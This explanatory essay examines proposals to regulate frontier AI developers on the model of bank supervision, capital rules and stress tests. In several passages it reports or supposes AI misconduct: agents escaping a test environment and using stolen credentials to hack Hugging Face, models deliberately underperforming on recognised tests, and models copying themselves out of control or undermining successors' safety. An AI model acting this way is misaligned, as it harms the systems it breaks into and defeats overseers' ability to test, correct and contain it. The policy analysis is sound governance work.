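# Proposals to Regulate Frontier AI Developers the Way Banks Are Regulated

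## How banks are regulated, and why AI invites the comparison

Since about 2023, researchers, companies and public officials have proposed using tools from bank regulation to oversee frontier AI developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Most of these tools come from prudential regulation, which aims to keep financial firms safe and solvent rather than to govern how they treat their customers. Some proposals borrow a single rule, such as the requirement that a bank raise part of its funding from its owners. Others call for a public supervisor like those that oversee banks, with staff who read a firm's internal papers and can act on what they find.

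### Why banks get special oversight

A bank takes deposits, which customers can usually withdraw at any time, and lends most of the money out for years. If enough borrowers default, the bank cannot repay its depositors. A bank with good loans can also fail if too many depositors withdraw at once, because it cannot call the loans in early. Bank failures therefore tend to be sudden, and a rumour can start one.

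The damage reaches people who never dealt with the bank. Other banks that lent to it take losses, and businesses that relied on it lose their credit. A bank deciding how much risk to take has little reason to consider this wider damage, because others bear most of it. Manhattan alone had eight banking panics between 1863 and 1911, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Understanding the Fed* (2025). Congress responded in 1913 by creating the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank.

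Outsiders also can't easily tell a safe bank from a dangerous one. A depositor does not see the bank's loans and could not value them anyway. In theory, depositors and lenders could discipline banks by moving their money to the safest ones. *Bank Capital Requirements*, a Congressional Research Service primer last updated in July 2026, explains that this works poorly because the government insures most depositors, so they have little reason to check how safe their bank is. The primer cites the 489 US bank failures from 2008 to 2013 as evidence that the earlier rules were too weak. Only 19 banks failed from 2018 to 2026, but three of those, all in 2023, were among the largest failures in the country's history.

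### Capital

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners and takes losses before depositors and other creditors do. Arithmetically, it is what remains when one subtracts everything the bank owes from everything the bank has. Regulators set the minimum in proportion to risk. They multiply each asset by a risk weight, add up the results to get the bank's risk-weighted assets, and require capital equal to a percentage of that total. Under the current US weights, most business loans count in full, most ordinary mortgages count at half their value and government bonds count for nothing. A small bank's books might look like this:

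| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business loans | 100 | 100% | 100 | 8 |
| Mortgages | 100 | 50% | 50 | 4 |
| Government bonds | 50 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 250 | | 150 | 12 |

Suppose the owners have put in exactly 12 and depositors the other 238. Business borrowers then default on loans worth 10. The bank's assets fall to 240, it still owes depositors 238, and the owners' stake shrinks from 12 to 2. The depositors lose nothing. A loss of 15 would have wiped out the owners' stake and left the depositors 3 short.

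A bank's capital is invested in loans and bonds rather than held as cash in a vault. It protects depositors because the bank does not have to repay it, so its value can fall without putting the bank in default. Capital is one kind of loss-absorbing buffer, a reserve that takes the damage when something goes wrong and keeps it from spreading. Most of the AI proposals also refer to buffers, though often ones that involve no money.

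Risk weights change a bank's incentives. If the example bank swapped its mortgages for business loans, its risk-weighted assets would rise to 200 and its owners would have to put up 16 instead of 12. Without weights, the bank could take the extra risk to earn a higher return, and its owners wouldn't have to put up any more. The scheme depends on the weights being right, and before the 2008 crisis some were badly wrong. The Congressional Research Service recounts that banks bought highly rated mortgage-backed securities partly because these paid more than other assets with the same weight. The securities then lost far more than expected.

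For this reason regulators also have a simpler rule as a backstop. The leverage ratio requires capital of at least 4% of total assets, however risky they are. The example bank needs 10 under this rule and has 12. If it sold everything and bought government bonds, the weighted rule would require no capital, but the leverage ratio would still require 10.

The 8% is also a minimum. Banks must hold a further 2.5% of risk-weighted assets if they want to pay dividends freely, and the largest face a surcharge of 1% to 4.5%. Regulators also revise the weights. In March 2026 they proposed cutting the weight on business loans from 100% to 95%, which would lower the example bank's minimum from 12 to 11.6. They also proposed tying the weight on a mortgage to the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. Even with decades of data on defaults, the numbers still depend partly on judgement and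 politics.

### The other tools

Regulation and supervision are different jobs, although the same agencies often do both. The Federal Reserve's *Supervising and Regulating Financial Institutions and Activities* describes regulation as writing the rules, and supervision as the monitoring and examining that follow. A narrower sense of supervision matters for AI, in which officials can obtain non-public information and have discretion over how to act on it. Small US banks are examined every 12 to 18 months, while the largest have dedicated full-time teams of examiners. The examiners put their findings in a confidential report and return to check whether the bank has fixed the problems. They can object to conduct that no specific rule forbids if they judge that it threatens the bank's "safety and soundness", an open-ended legal standard.

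Banks have two public guarantees. Deposit insurance repays customers of a failed bank up to a fixed limit, so they don't need to rush to withdraw their money. A lender of last resort, which in the United States is the Fed, makes short-term loans to banks that cannot borrow from anyone else. Both guarantees prevent panics, but they also weaken banks' incentive to be careful, which is one of the main reasons for requiring capital. Frontier AI developers have no equivalent of either guarantee, so the case for applying bank rules to them has to rest on harm to outsiders rather than on protecting a public safety net.

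A stress test estimates whether a firm would withstand a specified severe scenario. Judge explains in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing* that the regulator typically supplies the scenario, the bank supplies its data, and the regulator's model projects the losses. The 2026 US scenario was a severe global recession with extra strain in property and corporate debt. The projected losses help determine how much capital large banks must hold.

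A 1991 US law known as prompt corrective action imposes set restrictions on a bank as its capital falls through fixed levels, starting with a ban on dividends and ending, if necessary, with closure. The example bank, left with 2 of capital against 240 of assets, would already be in the lowest category, even though it could still repay every depositor. The law is meant to make regulators act before a bank's capital runs out.

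Systemic designation is an official finding that a firm's failure would endanger the wider system, and it brings stricter requirements. In the United States, a group of regulators called the Financial Stability Oversight Council can designate financial companies that are not banks, but it currently designates none. Large banks do not need to be designated because the stricter rules apply to them based on their size. Eight US banks also appear on an international list of the most important banks.

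A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private industry body that writes and enforces binding rules under a government agency's supervision. The best-known American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates securities brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA does not regulate banks, but it appears in AI proposals as often as the Fed does.

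### One firm or the whole system

Most of these tools work on one firm at a time. Regulators call this the microprudential approach, and before 2008 they did little else. But firms that each look safe can be dangerous together, because they own the same assets or lend to one another. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring Risk Across the Financial System* gives the example of a large institution whose failure weakens the firms that borrow from it or lend to it. Regulators use macroprudential oversight to look for these dangers. One of its tools is a countercyclical buffer, an extra capital requirement that regulators can raise in good times and release in bad ones. Regulators in the United States have kept it at zero since they created it, so its usefulness there is untested.

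The distinction matters for AI because nearly all existing safety work is of the first kind, in which a developer tests one model before one release. Mehta (2026) notes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that a trick for getting past the safeguards of one developer's model may also work on similar models elsewhere before any company has finished its own review. Developers that train and protect their models in much the same way may share a weakness that none of them would find by examining only its own models.

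### What frontier developers have in common with banks

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) put the number of frontier AI developers in the United States at five to ten, and the cost of producing each of the most advanced systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The number of developers is close to the number of American banks on the international list. A government could plausibly send a permanent team of examiners to each of ten firms, though such teams are too expensive to send to every software company in the country.

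Frontier AI could also harm outsiders. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models by their potential for severe risks to public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control. The victims would mostly be people with no contract with the developer and no say in its decisions. A developer that released a model early would get most of the profit but bear only part of the damage. The case for bank capital requirements rests on the same gap between the losses a firm bears and the losses it causes.

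Outsiders also cannot see what a developer has built. This problem looks harder in AI than in banking, because a developer may not know what its own model can do, whereas a bank's managers can usually find out what loans they have made. Anderljung and colleagues call this the unexpected capabilities problem. A model's overall performance improves smoothly with more computing power, but particular abilities can appear abruptly, and users keep finding new ones long after release. Mehta adds evidence that some models can deliberately underperform on tests that they recognise. An examiner at an AI company would therefore have to learn what the company knows, as a bank examiner does, and also help to find out things that nobody knows yet.

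Banks and AI developers also both face competitive pressure to take risks. In a boom, a cautious bank earns less than its reckless rivals until their loans go bad, and the financial system as a whole tends to take on more risk. Similarly, a developer that holds back a model for another two months of testing loses ground to competitors that don't. A common rule can help firms that would prefer to be careful, because each knows the others face the same delay.

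One limit of the comparison is already clear in the 2023 paper. Regulators can close or sell a failed bank, but a model can be copied beyond their reach. Within a week of Meta offering its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, users had posted the model's files on public websites. No requirement on Meta could have recalled those copies. This is a reason to act early in a model's life, and to doubt that bank-style tools would be enough by themselves.

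### Early advocates

Anderljung and colleagues were among the first to draw on finance in any detail. Their paper had 24 authors, several of whom worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. The group considered giving a supervisory authority the power to demand information and punish violations, and cited financial regulators who publish the names of firms they sanction and can revoke a licence to operate. They also discussed requiring licences to release the riskiest models, and perhaps to develop them, with banking, aviation and drug manufacturing as precedents. But they thought that requiring licences for the models of 2023 could impose burdens out of proportion to the risk.

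Pablo Hernández de Cos urged world leaders to use financial regulation as a blueprint for AI, according to the business news site Verdict. He was then chair of the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation.

Nathan Barnard, an AI governance researcher who has studied how central banks run stress tests, made a more specific argument from US financial regulation in a podcast interview. Central banks have technical staff and independence from elected politicians, which let them act quickly in a crisis, and Barnard thought an AI regulator built the same way could do the same. It would need a means of control comparable to a central bank's control over lending. Barnard suggested computing power, because training a leading model takes so much of it that the activity is hard to hide.

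Barnard's most interesting evidence is about competition between countries. After 2008, the major central banks all adopted demanding stress tests. Banks do move business to places with lighter rules, which might tempt governments to loosen their own, but Barnard found no sign that fear of losing business had held the central banks back. Aaron wondered how much of this came from economies that rise and fall together. That seems a fair worry, because the crisis frightened many governments at once and AI has not yet produced a similar shock.

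Barnard also argued that the good American financial laws, the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, came after disasters, and that laws passed before a crisis have a much poorer record. Barnard was not confident that AI would be different, and did not expect regulatory institutions of this kind to cope if AI systems began to improve themselves very rapidly. Even so, Barnard called the analogy "not terribly weak" and thought much of its value lay in seeing how complex regulation works in practice.

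Barnard thought regulators should keep the details of their tests secret, because a firm that knows them can prepare for the test and nothing else. The Fed has since moved towards openness, so an AI regulator that copied it today would be copying a more open test than the one Barnard admired. In September 2026 the Fed's board voted 6–1 to seek public comment every year on its stress-test scenarios and models, and to average the results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Federal Reserve (2026) gave transparency, public accountability and steadier capital requirements as its reasons.

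Later writers have used the comparison to design ways of regulating AI. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes that AI supervisors, like bank supervisors, have both access to information and the freedom to act on it, and argues that this combination suits a field where nobody can yet write good detailed rules. Mehta looks for AI counterparts to the numerical tools of bank regulation, such as capital ratios and risk weights.

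### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them against attack and report serious incidents, and a Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out how to comply. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate these models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher ("The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...", The Next Web, August 2026). Mehta reads the Act as largely exempting purely internal systems. In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026) describes two of them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework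 (a policy on which capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards), protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It comes closest to a bank examination because it will require annual independent audits from 2028, the first state law to do so, according to "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (Morrison Foerster, July 2026). At the federal level, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates models but, as Mehta notes, cannot compel incident reports. None of the duties described here requires a developer to set money aside to cover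 harm it might cause.

### The main positions

The proposals for going further differ over which part of bank regulation is worth copying, and one of them looks to other industries instead:

- a public AI supervisor with wide access to information and open-ended powers to intervene;
- safety requirements that tighten as a model's measured risk rises, on the pattern of risk-weighted capital;
- a minimum share of each developer's spending that must go to safety;
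- catastrophe bonds (whose investors lose money if a defined disaster occurs), liability shared among developers, or compulsory insurance;
- an industry-run regulator under government supervision, modelled on FINRA;
- government approval before release, as with medicines and nuclear reactors.

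## The case for an AI supervisor with open-ended powers

Wills's proposal is the closest to ordinary bank supervision. Its two elements, access to private information and discretion over how to act on it, depend on each other. Wide access already involves discretion, because officials who can demand any document have to choose which ones to demand. Officials with the power to intervene also need access, since they will often act too late if they know only what a company publishes.

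### When supervision is worth its risks

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), Wills does not recommend supervision for most industries. Wills considers supervisors' discretion dangerous in itself, because they hold real power and sometimes answer to no one in particular for how they use it. Wills therefore argues that governments should accept that discretion only if no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, supervision could achieve it, and the goal matters more than the risks of discretion.

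The goal of regulating frontier AI is to reduce severe risks without stifling useful work. Wills thinks detailed rules would fail at this because the technology changes too fast. A rule written today may not cover next year's danger, or may forbid something that turns out to be harmless. Lawsuits after the fact are a poor remedy for society-wide harms, such as help with building weapons. Many of the worst risks are still speculative, which is a reason to watch closely before imposing burdens. A supervisor can do that, and can tighten its demands if evidence of danger grows. Wills points to aviation, nuclear power, medicines and environmental protection, where companies also know more than the government does, as a sign that supervision can work.

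The first condition is the hardest to meet. It is fairly easy to show that rules alone or lawsuits alone would fall short, but Wills must show that no combination of lighter measures would be enough.

### The mechanism and the powers

Wills would have the legislature prohibit certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Officials would not have to show that a company had done anything wrong before they looked at its papers, because access would be a condition of doing the work at all. The powers run from mild to severe:

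- collecting regular reports on a developer's activities, safety measures and test results;
- reading internal documents, observing meetings and interviewing staff at any level;
- giving informal guidance, and passing good safety practices from one developer to another;
- requiring changes to a model or a business practice;
- delaying a release;
- prohibiting a deployment, or undoing one that has already happened;
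- revoking the developer's licence in extreme cases.

Wills expects supervisors to begin with the milder powers and to use the stronger ones only if they find serious risks. Undoing a deployment would do little if the model's files had already spread, as LLaMA's did. But the powers also cover models that the public never sees, so supervisors could learn of new capabilities before a company announced them and check how it was using its own models.

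### Whether disclosure would be enough

Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, prefers to start with lighter measures such as whistleblower protections, reporting requirements and transparency mandates, because they improve security without significantly hindering innovation. Such laws would give the government much of the information Wills wants it to have, but not the discretion. If these laws were enough, supervision would fail Wills's first condition.

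An even lighter option is to let companies decide for themselves what to disclose. In July 2026, without a supervisor forcing it to, OpenAI disclosed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to hack into Hugging Face, a hub for AI development. OpenAI also voluntarily brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR released a detailed report in late August.

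In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, as Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the company's stated reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to make sure AI systems can still be monitored. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, and fears that the company's messages about the dismissals have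 discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly.

OpenAI has not given details of the alleged violations, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. On either account, OpenAI decided what its employees could tell an outside investigator and what would happen to those it thought had said too much. A bank cannot decide what an examiner may ask to see. The dismissals are therefore good evidence that voluntary disclosure depends on a company's continued goodwill, but much weaker evidence against Bullock's approach, because a strong whistleblower law might protect such employees.

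Compulsory reporting also has gaps. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* notes that OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a public store of software packages, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach in Australia. The institute thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason, because the duty to report depends on how "serious incident" is defined. It recommends a broader reading of the duty and stronger incentives to report voluntarily. A supervisor with general access could ask about both incidents regardless of how the term is defined.

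### A permanent team for each developer

Some supporters of supervision want a dedicated team to supervise each company continuously. Some of the most serious dangers could arise before the usual pre-release tests, while a company uses a model for its own research. The model could undermine the safety of its successors or copy itself out of the company's control, or someone could steal it. An annual inspection would probably miss all of these.

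The Federal Reserve already supervises the largest banks this way. In 2014 it had 15 to 20 staff assigned exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks), a total of 120 to 160 people. Teams of the same size for five to ten frontier developers would require 75 to 200 people, all with skills that the developers pay far more for than a government does.

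A bank supervision team spends most of its time on daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports. It also meets people at the bank, from the board down to specialists, and asks how they became comfortable with particular decisions. Sometimes it studies one subject in depth. The team mainly judges whether the bank manages its own risks well, and it examines the underlying data when an answer looks wrong. An AI supervision team could likewise start with the developer's internal safety process, then try to reproduce a surprising test result.

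An AI supervisor would want to see whatever evidence the company's own safety staff rely on, with the closest attention to whatever matters most to their conclusions. That would include:

- the written reasoning that a model produces on its way to an answer;
- logs of the model's outputs, with customers' identities removed;
- versions of the model that do not refuse harmful requests, which testers use to find out what it can do;
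- research on the model's internal workings, and in some cases direct access to the model's files;
- training data, if someone may have tampered with it.

Developers could keep their training algorithms private, since these are commercially sensitive and a supervisor would probably learn little about safety from them. The team would not need to be based permanently at the company either. British bank supervisors tend to work from their own offices, while the US agency that oversees national banks tends to place staff inside the largest banks. The best reason to work on site at an AI developer is security, because examiners could inspect a model's files without taking a copy away.

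Even a permanent team would miss things. Two managers can talk privately and leave no record, and a team of 20 has to rely on the company to sort most of the information it receives. These problems are worse for a regulator with less access. The lack of agreed measures of risk is more troubling. Nuclear engineers can estimate how often a reactor core is likely to suffer damage, and banks have standard estimates of possible trading losses, but AI has no accepted equivalent. Supporters see this as a reason to prefer flexible supervisors to fixed rules, but it also makes a supervisor's mistakes harder to detect.

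### "Unsafe or unsound" in banking law

Much of a US bank supervisor's discretion rests on the phrase "unsafe or unsound practice", which the Federal Deposit Insurance Act uses but does not define. The best-known definition comes from John Horne, who in 1966 chaired the board that regulated savings and loan associations. He told Congress that the phrase covered conduct "contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation" that could, if it continued, lead to "abnormal risk or loss or damage" to the institution, its shareholders or the agencies that insure deposits.

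The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, and its decision in *In the Matter of Patrick Adams* (2014) illustrates how the system decides a contested case. Adams had run T Bank in Dallas, which processed checks that merchants created remotely, without the account holder's handwritten signature. The OCC's enforcement lawyers alleged that the bank had not vetted these merchants properly, and asked for a corrective order and a $100,000 penalty. An administrative judge held a hearing and recommended dismissal. The Comptroller, who heads the agency and makes the final decision, rejected the judge's legal reasoning but dismissed the case anyway, because sending it back would have prolonged it. The conduct took place from 2005 to 2007, the OCC brought charges in 2011, and the Comptroller ruled in 2014.

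If the agency wins such a case, it can order the bank to stop the practice and repair the damage. It can also impose fines, which in 2014 could reach $1 million a day, or 1% of the institution's assets, in the most serious cases. The agency can issue a temporary order before the hearing if waiting would probably make the bank insolvent, cause it large losses or harm its depositors. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) can also end a bank's deposit insurance. A bank or banker that loses can appeal to a federal court. Examiners can also issue a milder written criticism, called a "matter requiring attention", which requires the bank's board to correct the problem.

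Some courts have limited the phrase "unsafe or unsound practice", most notably the Fifth Circuit in *Gulf Federal Savings and Loan Association v. Federal Home Loan Bank Board* (1981). Gulf Federal had promised in its contracts to calculate interest on a 365-day year but used a 360-day year, which raised an 8% rate to about 8.11%. The regulator ordered refunds, partly because the practice might reduce public confidence in the lender. The court struck down the order, holding that the phrase covers only practices with a fairly direct effect on an institution's financial soundness. It warned that accepting the regulator's argument would lead to "open-ended supervision" of anything the public might consider unfair.

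In the Adams decision, the Comptroller rejected this narrower reading and found that the federal appeals courts disagreed about it. The Comptroller relied partly on a doctrine that required courts to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. An AI supervisor with an equally vague law therefore could not count on judges to accept its interpretation.

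### The narrower definition of 2026

Bank regulators have since moved away from open-ended powers. The OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2025) proposed a formal definition of "unsafe or unsound practice" centred on material financial harm. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for banks, supported the change, arguing that supervisors had read the phrase too broadly and distracted managers with criticisms of immaterial paperwork. Opponents replied that supervisors who wait until harm is likely will often act too late, and that the definition would keep them from dealing with unlikely but very damaging events.

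The agencies kept the main definition in their final rule, which appeared in the Federal Register (2026) on September 1 and took effect on November 2. A bank's practice is now unsafe or unsound only if it is imprudent and either has already materially harmed the bank's finances or, if continued, is likely to do so or to create a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. Horne's wording had covered possible consequences, but the agencies said a mere possibility would not be enough. They declined to attach a percentage to "likely".

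The OCC and FDIC set a lower bar for matters requiring attention. The harm only has to be one that an examiner could reasonably expect under current or foreseeable conditions, even if it is not the most likely outcome. In 2022, for example, an examiner could have foreseen a large rise in interest rates and criticised a bank that was vulnerable to one. The agencies believe this standard could have addressed the risks behind Silicon Valley Bank's failure in 2023. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

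### An AI version of the standard

The bank standard protects the bank and the fund that insures its depositors. Copied word for word, it would allow an AI supervisor to stop a developer from ruining itself, but not from endangering everyone else at a profit. Commenters on the bank rule noticed a similar gap, because a large bank can cause or spread a problem without losing much itself. The agencies answered that systemic risk was a separate concept. Sufranski, who opposed the rule, argues that the old phrase already covers risks to the wider economy even when the bank itself is in no danger. An AI law would have to settle this point explicitly. Adapted from Horne, its standard might read:

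> A practice is unsafe if it is contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent AI development and could lead, if continued, to an abnormal risk of severe harm to people outside the company.

Suppose a developer finishes training a model and immediately gives it to its own engineers as a coding agent, with access to the company's systems. The tests for hacking ability and sabotage will take another three weeks. The supervisor's staff put the chance of severe harm to outsiders during that time at 2%. The result depends heavily on which version of the bank standard the AI law follows, with harm to outsiders in place of harm to the bank:

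| Version | What the supervisor must show about harm | Result at a 2% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Horne's wording (1966) | An abnormal risk is a possible consequence | Can order the developer to stop |
| 2026 rule, for orders | Severe harm is likely | Cannot order it to stop |
| 2026 rule, for matters requiring attention | One could reasonably expect severe harm under foreseeable conditions | Can perhaps require the board to fix the problem |

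The escape at OpenAI helps the supervisor under the third version, because nobody could now call such an event unforeseeable. But under the bank rule, failing to correct a matter requiring attention does not by itself count as an unsafe practice. A developer that ignored the criticism for three weeks would finish its tests before the supervisor could do much about it.

A requirement that harm be likely suits AI badly, because the worst outcomes may be improbable. If one practice has a 60% chance of causing $50 million of damage and another has a 2% chance of causing $10 billion, the expected damage is $30 million from the first and $200 million from the second, yet only the first is likely to cause harm. A better standard would lower the required probability as the possible harm grows. The federal appeals court in Washington has come close to this for banks, with a test of whether a practice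 poses a "reasonably foreseeable undue risk".

The supervisor would also have to show that the developer had been imprudent. That would be fairly easy if most developers finish these tests before letting staff use a model. If most of them do what this one did, the supervisor would have to argue that the whole industry is careless. Bank regulators reserve the right to make that argument, and the Comptroller held in the Adams case that examiners can act on a novel practice before the agency has issued guidance. The examiners must still point to a more general standard that the practice violates. AI has few such standards so far, and the companies wrote many of them in their own safety frameworks.

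### Arbitrary decisions and uncertain rules

Many of the objections to such a standard concern the rule of law. Officials with wide discretion may treat similar companies differently or punish one they dislike, and a developer may not know how to comply. Wills accepts both as real drawbacks. Banks still complain about not knowing how to comply, even after decades of experience. Flagstar Bank told the FDIC that the 2025 proposal never defined "generally accepted standards of prudent operation" and that its explanation of the phrase was circular. The agencies refused to write a list in the final rule and left the matter to examiners' judgement.

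*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the best reply on uncertainty. It compares broad principles, such as a duty to keep systems safe and secure, with specific rules, such as a duty to test for dangerous capabilities by a set method. Rules are easier to follow and enforce, but they go out of date and encourage companies to tick boxes. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles and close oversight, building up the regulator's expertise quickly, and writing more rules as good practices emerge. Some rules could come at once, such as a list of the information developers must report about each model.

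Schuett and colleagues explicitly assume that risks are poorly understood, that safety methods are immature and that developers are best placed to improve those methods. They also assume that a regulator can judge a company's safety practices more easily than it can design them, and that a handful of very large companies can cope with some legal uncertainty. They would favour more rules if adequate safety measures already existed, if universities or other outsiders could develop new ones about as well as the companies can, or if legal certainty were a main goal. They assume too that developers' interests differ from the public's, but admit that the implication is unclear. It might be a reason to distrust developers with broad principles, or a reason to expect them to exploit the wording of rules.

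The move from principles to rules may also take much longer than the paper implies. Bank regulators worked with Horne's definition for about sixty years before two of them replaced it, and they still haven't defined prudent banking in detail. An AI law could set deadlines, for instance by requiring the supervisor to publish its main expectations every year and to turn the settled ones into rules.

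Despite all this, a supervisor could still act arbitrarily, and a company that can live with uncertainty can still be treated unfairly. Procedural protections do more to prevent this. Banks can get a hearing and appeal to a court, and the 2026 rule requires examiners to base their findings on "objective facts and sound reasoning". An AI supervisor could have the same duties. It would also need the power to issue temporary orders, followed by a prompt hearing, because a decision that took three years would come too late in a dispute over three weeks of internal use.

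## The case for safety requirements that rise with measured risk

A bank's minimum capital is set by a formula rather than an examiner's judgement, so it rises with risk even when examiners have noticed nothing wrong. Two proposals would apply a similar rule to frontier developers. In a July 2026 paper, Mehta proposes scoring AI models on three measures and tightening the safeguards on a model as its scores worsen. Peter Chatwell, a former investment-bank trader who now works on explainable AI (systems whose reasoning people can check), would instead require developers to set money aside, with larger amounts for models whose behaviour is harder to verify.

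### Mehta's three measures

Mehta's scheme covers models that developers use internally for research, testing and their own production work, because most existing rules apply only at release. Developers, outside testers and government evaluators would report dangerous capabilities and security breaches to a government clearinghouse, which would pass each report to specialists in that kind of threat. The reports would include the model's scores.

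Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a model could do if it pursued the wrong goals:

> ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computing power used to train the model, counted in arithmetic operations. A is the model's autonomy, from 0 for a model that cannot act by itself to 1 for the most autonomous system in the industry so far. R is its reach, the share of users and other computer systems it could affect, scaled so that the most widely deployed model scores 1. The formula resembles risk-weighted assets, with computing power in place of loans.

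A very capable model with no connection to other systems would have a reach near 0, and so an ECAR near 0, but its developer could connect it quickly. Mehta would therefore set a minimum reach value for highly capable models and have officials recalculate a model's ECAR whenever its reach changes.

Cumulative Red-Team Hours count the time that experts have spent attacking the model to find its weaknesses, adjusted for who they are and what they can see:

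> Weighted hours = the sum, over all groups of testers, of hours × independence × access

The independence weight is at most 1. The access weight is 1.0 for testers who can examine the model's internals, 0.7 for those who can train it further, 0.4 for those who can only send it requests but have raised usage limits, and 0.2 for those with ordinary access. Mehta would require stronger safeguards for lightly tested models because their safety is more uncertain, but does not treat the total as a measure of safety, since a heavily tested model may still be dangerous.

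The Alignment Robustness Score, from 0 to 1, measures how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure. Testers give the model hostile prompts and long tasks in unfamiliar conditions, then check whether it still refuses harmful requests, follows its developer's policies and uses its tools with restraint.

### Model X

Mehta works through the hypothetical case of Model X, a research agent used by about 400 researchers inside a large developer. It has many tools and a persistent memory, and it can carry out long tasks. It isn't allowed to deploy code by itself, but it can write to an automated pipeline that supplies code to the company's live products, so it could affect far more than 400 people.

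Training took 3 × 10^26 operations. The best estimates of autonomy and reach are 0.70 and 0.15:

> 3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10^25

The developer has only partly disclosed which tools the model can use, so its autonomy could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.85. Its reach could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.25. Mehta would use the top of both ranges:

> 3 × 10^26 × 0.85 × 0.25 = 6.4 × 10^25

The strictest tier starts at 5 × 10^25, so Model X falls into it on the cautious figure but not on the best estimate. Uncertainty about reach matters more to this result than the partial disclosure of tools that Mehta blames. If reach had been known to be 0.15, even an autonomy of 0.85 would have given only 3.8 × 10^25. If full disclosure had confirmed an autonomy of exactly 0.70, the cautious figure would still have been 5.25 × 10^25, which is in the strictest tier.

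The principle is still a good one, because a developer that withholds information gets the worst score in the plausible range and so usually gains by disclosing more. But a developer whose true score is worse than any in the range does better by withholding information, so officials would have to make the ranges wide enough to prevent that.

The testing record looks strong until the weights are applied:

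| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team, with full access to internals | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Hired outside team, able to train the model further | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute, with raised usage limits | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

A model in the top tier needs 1,000 weighted hours. The developer's own team alone would have met that requirement if its hours had counted in full. Model X also scores 0.62 for robustness, below the minimum of 0.75. It refuses harmful requests reliably in short tests but less reliably during long tasks in unfamiliar conditions.

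Four controls follow:

- the model can send data out only to approved destinations;
- it loses its connection to the code pipeline until an independent audit is complete;
- the developer cannot give it more users or more tools;
- independent testers must evaluate it before officials reconsider its tier, which also adds to its weighted hours.

These controls fit the risks well. For example, cutting off the pipeline removes the main route by which Model X could affect the company's products. But Mehta gives no formula for deriving the four controls from the three scores, whereas a bank can multiply its risk-weighted assets by 8% to get the exact amount of capital it needs. The thresholds and access weights are all illustrative. Nobody has piloted the scheme, and Mehta suggests starting with a voluntary trial at a single developer.

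### Tighter rules when the whole industry speeds up

Mehta also wants requirements to rise when capability surges across the industry, modeled on the countercyclical capital buffer for banks. Under the Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements*, national regulators can set this buffer between zero and 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. They start from the credit-to-GDP gap, which is how far borrowing relative to the size of the economy has risen above its long-run trend. Regulators have to publish this figure but do not have to follow it. They give banks up to 12 months' notice of an increase, while a cut takes effect immediately.

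The AI counterpart is a Capability Surge Index. Its main input is recent growth in the combined ECAR of leading models at the most important developers. Mehta adds two faster-moving inputs: whether models have crossed thresholds in tests for dangerous capabilities, and how steeply scores are rising on standard tests of AI agents. Officials would make the final decisions but would have to explain them publicly with reference to the index. The index would cover a period of weeks to a few quarters, since a year's notice would be useless in AI. If one model crossed a danger threshold in the meantime, officials could tighten its controls immediately.

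Mehta expects this to dampen racing between developers. A moving threshold is also harder to plan a release around than a fixed one.

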